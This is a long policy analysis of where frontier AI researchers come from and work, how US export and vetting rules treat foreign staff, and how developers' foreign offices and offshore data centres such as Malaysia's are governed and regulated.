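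OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek don't publish the nationalities of their staff. Most available figures describe people who write papers for NeurIPS, a large and selective machine learning conference.

### Where top researchers trained and where they work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) has the most recent count. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025. They treated the country of a person's undergraduate degree as the country of origin, then recorded where that person worked in 2026. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, had used the same method on smaller samples from 2019 and 2022.

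The table's 2019 column comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the sample sizes for the later years come from *The two-horse AI talent race* (Hindustan Times).

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers in the sample | 675 | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 20% | 13% |
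| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The American share fell quickly, but the conference also grew. If the samples are representative, the number of authors working in the United States roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the number in China quadrupled.

China also draws a larger share of its researchers from its own universities than the United States does. According to Hindustan Times, 97% of the roughly 4,100 researchers working in China took their first degree there, while only 34% of the roughly 3,500 in the United States took theirs in America.

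The Economist did its own count using a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. The results appeared in Spanish in La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*. About half of the authors had begun their studies in China and, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, 37% worked there. Both figures are several points below Carnegie's, perhaps because Carnegie could only use authors with detailed online profiles. Among authors at American institutions, about 35% had a first degree from China, and about the same share had one from the United States.

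Conference authors are a poor stand-in for the staff of a frontier developer. Universities publish far more than companies do, and the student who ran one experiment counts as much as the person who had the idea. The figures on the companies themselves are patchy:

- The Economist found that 15% of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but the list included marketing, design and management staff.
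- Half the researchers on a leaked list of Meta's new superintelligence team in 2025 came from China.
- CSET estimated that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, a category that takes in Americans who studied abroad.

### Whether Chinese researchers stay in America

Sheehan and Zhuang examined whether years of tension between the American and Chinese governments had driven Chinese researchers out of the United States. They tracked the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and studied or worked at an institution headquartered in the United States. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere.

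With only 100 people in the group, the true rate could be from about 79% to 92%. The count goes by the employer's headquarters, so someone at an American company's laboratory in Beijing could also be counted as having stayed. Everyone in the group had reached an American institution by 2019, so the result may not hold for more recent graduates. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a doctoral student at the University of Texas guessed that 30% of the AI researchers around them go back.

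The ten who left for China did well there. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot.

In a 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 had never had one outside China. Another 80 had at some point had an American affiliation, and most of those 80 are now in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave.

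Their sample can't support that conclusion because it starts with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, and so leaves out the Chinese researchers who stayed in California. Sheehan and Zhuang start with researchers in the United States, which is the right starting point for this question, and find that few leave.

The DeepSeek study is much better evidence that China can build strong models without sending people abroad. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, had already found this for DeepSeek's first five papers, and the share of researchers who never left China has since fallen only slightly, from 55.2% to 53.5%. Experience abroad may still matter for the core team. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, the records show only ten with careers entirely in China.

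### Birthplace, education, citizenship and residence

These studies track degrees and employers, but people often describe the results as if they were about nationality. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), for example, described 42% of top researchers as "foreign nationals" working in another country, although it had only looked at where they went to university.

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet dataset, grew up in Sichuan but counts as American when researchers are classified by where they took their first degree, because she studied at Princeton. Kaiming He counts as Chinese because he studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He did his best-known work at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and now has posts at MIT and Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

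Four facts about a researcher get mixed up in this way, and each matters for something different:

- **Birthplace** affects how long an immigrant waits for American permanent residence, because the law caps employment-based green cards by country of birth. People born in China often wait years.
- **Education** shows which country paid for the training and where the person first had colleagues.
- **Citizenship** determines which government can call on the person as its own, and usually which country counts as the destination of a deemed export.
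- **Legal residence** decides whether American export law treats the person as foreign at all.

### How a deemed export works

The deemed export rule can make showing technology to an employee count as an export. To find out whether it needs a licence, a company has to work through several steps:

1. Do the regulations control this technology or source code? They leave out published research, and most people at an AI laboratory never need controlled material.
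2. Will the job reveal it, as reading the code would?
3. Is the employee a foreign person? A permanent resident isn't.
4. If so, which country does the export go to? The rule looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so someone born in Shanghai who became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.
5. Would sending the technology to that country require a licence? If it would, and no exception applies, the company must apply.

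Lin and Chen are two invented researchers who were born in Hangzhou, are Chinese citizens and work for the same laboratory in San Francisco. Lin has a work visa and Chen has a green card. The laboratory asks them to help design its own AI chip, using source code that is subject to US export controls.

Lin is a foreign person, so showing her the code counts as an export to China. Export law has exceptions for nationals of partner countries but no comparable ones for Chinese nationals, so the laboratory needs a licence. The application covers Lin alone and includes her résumé, and she can't see the code until the Commerce Department decides. Chen can start the same afternoon, although her loyalties, family and citizenship are no different from Lin's. If Chen took the code on a trip to Beijing, however, that would be an ordinary export, and she would need a licence like anyone else.

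An AI model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored. Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of an employee who tests whether an unreleased model will help with chemical weapons. If the model does help, its answer may be controlled. Some answers could fall under the separate rules on military technology, under which the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. The laboratory may not know which rules apply until it has seen the answer.

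### The proposal to bar foreign staff

Khawam and Schnabel, citing The Information, report that administration officials floated barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models. Companies objected, and the executive order of June 2026 did not include the proposal. Days later, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic imposed much the same restriction on that company for eighteen days, since it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that applying such a rule to every company might make developing frontier models illegal, given how many foreigners work on them. That goes too far, because companies could apply for licences, but hundreds of applications for one project would slow it badly.

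The government had also shown some interest in a milder approach. A week before the letter, a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with AI companies on security, which could include helping them vet staff.

Khawam and Schnabel want laboratories to match the checks to the damage a person could do:

- Most staff would go through a check of their legal status and of government lists.
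- People who use unreleased models, or test them for weapons and hacking abilities, would go through a review of their foreign contacts, travel and financial ties.
- The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a government security clearance, with continuing checks.

Laboratories would also log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Defence contractors and chip makers have run similar plans for decades.

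California law makes it harder to screen job candidates for ties to foreign intelligence services. Candidates have the right to a copy of certain background reports, so a company that hires an outside firm to do the screening may have to show them the results. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation. This would solve the legal problem, but an engineer could then lose a job over an accusation that neither she nor her employer can read.

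Vetting by conduct may also be less neutral than it sounds. Regular trips to China and continuing contact with people there count as warning signs, and anyone with parents in Shanghai is likely to have both. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many recent prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed, and that 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said in a 2021 survey that they felt racially profiled by the government.

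### The security argument

People can favour strict limits on foreign researchers without believing that most of them are disloyal. One person with the right access might copy a model's weights, and the theft could not be undone. A researcher who would never choose to spy may have relatives whom a foreign security service can threaten, and a check at hiring won't catch a threat made three years later. Competing companies also have little reason to turn down a brilliant applicant for the sake of national security. If the loss of one model could cost the country its lead, even a small reduction in the risk might be worth losing some good researchers.

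Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argues that spies can learn a lot just from knowing what a company is working on and who its partners are, Mint reports. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

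The clearest proven case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files about the data centres where Google trains AI, while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of them his own. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that he allegedly copied material into a notes app first to avoid detection, and had a colleague scan his badge so he seemed to be at work. Mint reports that a former Google engineer was convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China.

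The OpenAI case is newer and remains an allegation. On 30 September 2026 a security team found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested an engineer on OpenAI's product team on 9 October. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that the criminal complaint accuses him of intercepting conversations but doesn't explain why he wanted the recordings. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

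The attorney general described the OpenAI case as an attempt by "a Saudi national" to steal sensitive communications. But according to Mint, the engineer is also a permanent resident of the United States, so he isn't a foreign person under export law, and a ban on foreign persons would not have applied to him. A search for bugs and then a camera in the room led to his arrest. In Ding's case, by the prosecutors' account, Google's monitoring missed the uploads for about a year. Both cases support stricter security inside laboratories much more clearly than a rule about visas.

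### The talent argument

The opposing argument is that if about a third of the top researchers at American institutions trained in China and another third elsewhere abroad, a rule that drives many of them away would damage the American lead faster than most spies could. Some of them would also go to work for Chinese companies.

The best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The American government accused him of communist sympathies, kept him under partial house arrest and let him go in 1955 to China, where he led its missile programme.

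A March 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm". It acknowledges that theft is a real problem and recommends tight controls in clearly defined sensitive areas, with openness elsewhere. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie count, wants Washington to revoke the 2020 proclamation that limits visas for some Chinese graduate students.

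The argument that laboratories need foreign talent is strongest against a general ban on foreign staff. It is weaker against a rule that keeps a small number of people away from the model weights, since a laboratory can refuse a few transfers between teams without losing its staff. Graded access therefore looks like the better policy, provided that laboratories apply it to citizens too, because an American with debts can sell the weights as easily as anyone else.

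Graded access does not stop people from lawfully leaving with what they know. Yao Shunyu, a researcher at OpenAI, moved to Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. He could be useful there without copying anything. A government could stop such moves only by controlling where researchers may go.

### China's limits on travel

China reportedly restricts travel by some AI staff. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might have them detained as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at America's request in 2018. Those who travelled anyway had to report their plans before leaving and brief the authorities on their return. The Information then reported that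 some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and could not travel freely.

These reports rely on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how many researchers the limits affect or how strictly officials apply them. The reports are more credible because Manus's co-founders could not leave China in 2026 while regulators reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Chinese law already lets officials stop a citizen from leaving on national security grounds, so they don't need a special rule for AI.

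The travel limits probably explain little of the rise in the share of Chinese graduates who work at home. The Carnegie Endowment study attributes the rise to good jobs in China and tighter American visa rules. The limits could even hurt Beijing by discouraging researchers abroad from returning, because they may not be able to leave again.

The United States doesn't usually stop its researchers from travelling, but it has restricted what they may do abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. Chen's green card would have given her access to the controlled code and also made her subject to this rule. The rule would stop applying to Lin once she left the United States.

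### Reading a company's nationality from its staff

DeepSeek's researchers mostly studied in China, live there and have worked there for most of their careers, so its staff count as Chinese by any of these measures. For an American laboratory, the result depends on the measure. Half of Meta's superintelligence team would be Chinese by origin, but probably nearly all of it would be American by residence.

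Judging an institution's nationality by the origins of its staff would also give strange results elsewhere. MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi, hires most of its professors from abroad, but people still regard it as Emirati. An engineer's origin isn't evidence of who runs the company. The Chinese government can put pressure on a Chinese citizen at OpenAI, which is a serious security problem, but it can't direct OpenAI through her.

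Residence is more informative than origin, at least for Reich's question about whose skills a company builds. If Lin and Chen spend ten years in San Francisco, their experience mostly benefits nearby companies and universities, and Sheehan and Zhuang's figures suggest they would probably stay. Origin is more useful for assessing how exposed a company is to rules against foreign staff. A Chinese rule would hardly affect DeepSeek, whereas an American one could take Lin off her project until she got a green card.

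## Research offices abroad and companies claimed by two countries

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and about 2,000 staff in Britain. They develop their skills there, but an American company owns the models they make, so both countries have some reason to call the laboratory theirs.

A dual national claim exists when two countries each treat a company, or a large part of one, as their own and each have a tie to it that the other lacks. Hosting an office isn't enough. OpenAI's European headquarters is in Dublin, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026), but people don't generally consider it an Irish company.

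### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. The founders reportedly persuaded Google to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology, but Google never publicly named its members. They also spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. In May 2021, just after Google ended the talks, the Wall Street Journal reported that the founders had asked for a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI.

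In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI research group in California. Hassabis runs the combined laboratory from London, but many of the people who build Gemini work in California. Britain therefore has the headquarters of a larger but less British organisation than DeepMind was before the merger.

The British government makes a fairly modest claim to Google DeepMind. In a press release about their cooperation, it called the laboratory "British-founded", which would stay true even if Google closed the London office. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that the government planned a £40 million state-backed research laboratory after officials realised that Britain had no homegrown competitor to the leading American ones, so they apparently didn't count Google DeepMind.

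Britain has power over the laboratory's staff and offices but little say over who owns it. Ministers can use the National Security and Investment Act to review takeovers completed since November 2020, so they cannot use it to review the 2014 sale. They could probably review a future sale to another buyer.

For anything more, the government depends on Google's agreement. Hassabis signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), but the other party to it is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Its main terms are:

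- The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models.
- British scientists get priority access to its scientific tools, such as AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA.
- Google DeepMind will try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.
- Google and the government will explore offering Gemini to government departments.

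The voluntary memorandum lasts 36 months and has no legal force. It does not cover the models' weights, release decisions, or what happens to British users if the US government restricts a model. A separate research agreement commits the two teams to share data and ideas and publish together, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. One of their first topics is how to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

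### OpenAI and Anthropic in London and Zurich

OpenAI and Anthropic have much smaller offices in London, and most of their staff there are not researchers. The figures below come from City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, Eastern Eye's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base* and Mediafax's *Guvernul britanic încearcă să atragă startup-ul AI Anthropic*, all published in early 2026.

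| Developer | Staff in Britain | Of whom researchers | Space in new London office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | About 2,000 | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI | About 200 | About 30 | More than 500 people |
| Anthropic | About 200 | About 60 | 800 people |

In February OpenAI said it would make London its largest research hub outside the United States. Its London researchers had already worked on GPT-5.2 and on Codex, its coding assistant, and its research chief, Mark Chen, said they would "own key components" of its frontier research. If they do, their work will be more central than that of most of the foreign laboratories that the Office of Technology Assessment described in 1994, which often adapted products to local markets. However, the London team has only 30 people, which limits how many components it can own.

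OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in Zurich, where ETH, the Swiss technical university, trains many researchers. In September 2025 Anthropic planned more than 100 new posts across Dublin, London and Zurich, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025), but it hasn't published a headcount for Zurich. OpenAI announced its Zurich office in December 2024, after hiring three researchers from Google DeepMind in the same city. All three left for Meta about half a year later. A new research office may therefore depend on only a few people.

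Britain also signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew from a large data centre project in north-east England in April 2026, blaming energy costs and uncertainty over copyright law. But days later it signalled that it would more than double its British workforce.

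### Britain's approach to Anthropic

On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon notified Anthropic that it considered the company a supply chain risk, a step that Rosen (2026) describes as unprecedented against an American company. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Dario Amodei inviting Anthropic to expand in the city. Officials at Britain's technology ministry drew up proposals ranging from a bigger office to listing the company's shares in London as well as New York. One person familiar with the plans called the dual listing "the dream". The officials planned to present the proposals to Amodei on a visit in late May.

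Anthropic announced its 800-person office in mid-April, before the planned visit. Rowan Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House told The National that the Pentagon dispute might have sped up the expansion, which could also be a signal to the Trump administration. But she thought the expansion would probably have happened within a few years anyway because of the talent and the business case. The timing supports her view, since companies rarely find and lease an office of that size in six weeks, and Anthropic had been planning to hire in London since at least the previous September.

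The dual listing didn't happen, and Anthropic chose Nasdaq. Britain got the part of its proposal that Anthropic had its own reasons to want.

### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, now called Microsoft Research Asia. In 2015 four of its researchers (Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun) published ResNet, a neural network design in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. This let researchers train much deeper networks, and today's language models still use the idea. Kaiming He left for Facebook in California, and the other three went to Chinese companies. Other former staff hold senior positions at the Chinese AI companies SenseTime and DeepSeek, according to The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*.

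Microsoft earned only 1.5% of its revenue in China in 2024. Its executives considered leaving the country in 2023 but decided to stay, partly to keep access to Chinese engineers, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. They also considered closing the laboratory. American export controls had limited what its staff could work with, and Microsoft no longer did quantum computing research in China.

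Microsoft kept the laboratory open but moved people out. Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Brain Drain" MS Withdraws AI Research Center in China* reports that in 2023 the company was seeking visas to bring 20 to 40 of the laboratory's specialists to a new site in Vancouver. Microsoft Research Asia now also has sites in Tokyo and Singapore.

In 2024 Microsoft made a much larger offer to its engineers across China, not only those in the laboratory. The South China Morning Post (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it went to 700 to 800 people, mostly in machine learning. Reuters' sources later said it went to 1,000 people and that about a third accepted. Many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and technology companies instead, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families.

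The numbers come from unnamed people and don't quite agree, but they indicate that most of the engineers the American owner asked to leave China stayed, and some took their experience to its competitors.

Chinese companies have research sites abroad too. The Chinese search company Baidu opened an AI laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, in 2014, and Dario Amodei worked there before he joined Google. In 2017 its researchers showed that a model's errors fall predictably as its training data grows, an early version of the scaling laws that Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. Baidu's Californian office therefore had some influence on an American laboratory's strategy.

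ByteDance's Seed team, which develops its AI models, has researchers in Singapore and the United States as well as China. Alibaba's research arm has a laboratory in Singapore that has made models for Southeast Asian languages. The sizes of these sites are unclear.

### What the host country gets

The best-documented gain for a host country is in skills. Besides the Beijing and Sunnyvale examples, Mistral's founders had worked in American-owned research offices in Paris. In each case, the host country's companies later employed people trained by a foreign company. But these are well-known successes, and nobody has counted the offices that had no such effect.

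The same offices can also make it harder for local companies to hire. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London office space in the first four months of 2026, against 211,000 in the whole of 2025. She argues that the newcomers are bidding up pay for the staff that British start-ups need. This raises Tyson's old question of what the researchers would otherwise be doing. In London, some would probably be at British start-ups and others in California.

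Britain has worked hardest for the chance to test models. AISI examined each of Anthropic's models before release until 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, although similar American organisations had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time.

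The two companies employed similar numbers of people in Britain, so the size of the London office doesn't explain the difference. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that some British officials suspected Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, though nobody has confirmed this. Anthropic declined to comment on AISI, but had said it was coordinating with the American government to give more partners access, at home and abroad. Washington therefore probably had at least some say in when foreigners got the model.

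It is harder to show that a host gains influence over a developer. AISI can publish what it finds, and developers have changed safeguards after working with it, but they can do that for a testing body in any country, whether or not they have an office there. An office can also give the company influence over the host. Anthropic hired Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, as a senior adviser in 2025. When OpenAI names energy prices and copyright as reasons for dropping a data centre, ministers who want its next investment have a reason to consider its views on both.

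The memoranda give AISI "priority technical access" to test models, but they don't give Britain a copy of any model or a vote on when one is released.

Britain also got no priority in a crisis, and the 200 staff, the planned office and the 2025 memorandum made no visible difference. After the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, Downing Street asked for an exemption. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a source put the chances at zero, and that American officials expected to lift the restriction for everybody or nobody. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported the refusal a day later.

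In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) worried that repeated bans would make American companies less willing to hire in London. A manager can't easily put a London team on a new model if a letter from Washington might lock the team out within hours. The risk is smaller for Google DeepMind, because Google couldn't quickly replace the people who run it. If engineers in London are as reluctant to move as those in Beijing were, Alphabet would lose many of them by moving the laboratory to California. Their reluctance probably protects Britain's share of the laboratory better than anything in the memorandum.

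## Computing power located abroad

Researchers may be reluctant to move, but they don't have to live near the computers they use. An engineer in Beijing can start and monitor a training run on machines in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. AI developers choose sites for cheap electricity, quick permits and favourable export rules, and they often don't own the buildings or the chips.

To work out which country a data centre belongs to, it helps to ask four questions:

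- Whose territory does it stand on? That country's government can inspect it, tax it or cut off its power.
- Who owns and runs it? The operator controls the machines from day to day, and its home government can give it orders.
- Who made the chips? Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made mostly in Taiwan. American export law follows them to other countries because it covers foreign-made products that depend on American technology.
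- Who may use it? The operator's contracts settle this, within whatever limits export law sets.

| Site | Territory | Owner or operator | Chips | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aolani's planned cluster | Malaysia | Aolani Cloud, through a Cayman Islands holding company | Nvidia | ByteDance |
| Monarch campus, from late 2027 | United States | Nscale, a British company | Nvidia | Anthropic |
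| Colossus | United States | SpaceX | Nvidia | xAI and Anthropic |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle run it | Nvidia | OpenAI |
| HUMAIN's planned site for xAI | Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN | Nvidia | xAI |

The chips column is the same in every row, so the American government has some say over all five sites.

### How many countries have AI data centres

Researchers at the University of Oxford took a census of the AI chips that public cloud companies offer in each country. According to *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), the census divided the world into three groups. Countries in the "Compute North" have enough chips to develop AI models, those in the "Compute South" can mostly only run them, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no meaningful capacity. In June 2025 the New York Times used the Oxford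 data to count 32 countries, about one in six, with data centres specialised for AI. It also reported that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the AI data centres that other organisations could use.

Three of the Oxford researchers, Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, later mapped countries by the nationality of the cloud provider and of the chip maker as well as by location. A country can do well on location and badly on the other two measures if, for example, an American company runs American chips on its soil. But a census of public clouds leaves out the private clusters that developers and armies build, and the number of countries with data centres gives little indication of how much computing power each one has.

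*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that location matters less than operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system and to make and carry out decisions about it. By that standard, most host governments have little control. Malaysia can cut the power to a data centre in Johor, but it can't see from outside the building which company's model the machines are training.

### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

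The United States has banned sales of the best AI chips to Chinese companies since October 2022. Until November 2026 the ban mostly covered deliveries of the chips, so Chinese companies could generally rent them in other countries, except for some dangerous uses. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud company would train models for Chinese customers to use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

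An early example is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in 32 server racks in Indonesia, under a deal worth about $100 million. American politicians were especially concerned that the Indonesian operator had bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. The operator had equipped a data centre for one Chinese tenant, which is harder to defend than renting out spare capacity.

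In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance would use 500 racks in Malaysia holding about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, a firm called Aolani Cloud would own and run the equipment, which would cost around $2.5 billion. Aolani then had only about $100 million worth of hardware, and it wasn't clear who was paying for the rest. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

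The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* adds that Aolani's backers include K3 Ventures, a Singaporean venture capital firm, and that Aolani had been leasing older Nvidia chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. Aolani said its customers do not own the chips. ByteDance wanted the new Blackwell chips for its customers abroad and for research outside China. It has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle.

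The evidence about models trained in data centres abroad is weaker. Telepolis relays press reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen models, and ByteDance its Doubao models, on Nvidia chips in rented South-East Asian data centres, but the reports don't establish how much of the training took place there.

Renting chips abroad is different from smuggling them into China. In late 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was training on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, founder of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. On 24 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, and American and Singaporean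 authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

Chinese companies can also get some American chips legally at home. The Decoder reports that in January 2026 China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Under the performance measure in American export law, a B200 equals a little over two H200s, so the planned Malaysian cluster, the best-known one offshore, equals roughly 80,000 H200s. The approved imports would provide about five times as much computing power, although approval doesn't mean that the chips arrived.

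Satariano and Wu (2026), in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, describe American and Chinese technology giants spending billions on huge data centres in Malaysia. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that the country has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. All of Peninsular Malaysia drew about 20,000 megawatts at its peak in 2024, so a large part of the data centres' capacity can't be running yet.

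### American legislation on remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to remote use. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed its version when BIS issued its own rule in November, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

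The Cloud Security Act, a more modest bill, faces the same deadline. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that two members of the House introduced it on 26 June 2026. It would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about customers they suspect of misuse.

BIS's rule of 19 November requires a licence for chips that a data centre anywhere will use to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of remote computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which works out at about 330 B200s. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would be more than a hundred times that size. National Law Review notes that the rule covers access through a middleman and counts linked data centres together, so splitting the chips between buildings wouldn't avoid the licence requirement.

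The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems" such as those that online shops and social media companies use. ByteDance's TikTok is built around one, but the chips that run it could train a language model the next day. An operator that relied on the exemption would therefore have to know what its tenant was computing.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. An operator needs authorisation to start using them for restricted customers. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they risk losing future shipments.

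This part of the rule is more open to challenge than the controls on new shipments. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule departs from BIS's old position on cloud services, and that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers from Congress. Now BIS seems to be regulating what a Malaysian company does with machines in Malaysia. BIS can answer that its regulations have long treated a change in the use of an exported item as a transfer that may need a licence. That answer is reasonable, but BIS weakened it by telling cloud companies the opposite for years.

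The rule has already affected spending plans. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) cites four people who say the three companies are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives. In Malaysia, a former manager of a data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". He said that half of the electricity that operators had reserved years ahead was for Chinese clients.

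American companies may take over some of the unused space. The new licence requirement for Malaysia doesn't apply to qualifying American buyers, so an American developer could move into a building in Johor that a Chinese developer has to leave.

### American developers in the Gulf and Europe

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. OpenAI's part of it, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster, and the partners said its first 200 megawatts would start running in 2026. HUMAIN and xAI announced a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia that November.

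These are announced capacities, and each site will get only as many chips as Washington licenses. The Gulf states are among the countries that need a licence for advanced chips, and the exclusion for American buyers in Malaysia doesn't extend to them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, each company's full allowance of chips would use around 70 megawatts. These allowances don't limit the whole region, because American operators such as Microsoft apply for their own licences.

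The conditions on access to American chips also extend to a company's investments. The Decoder links G42's sale of its Chinese holdings to its need for Nvidia chips, because American officials feared that Chinese companies would get restricted hardware through G42.

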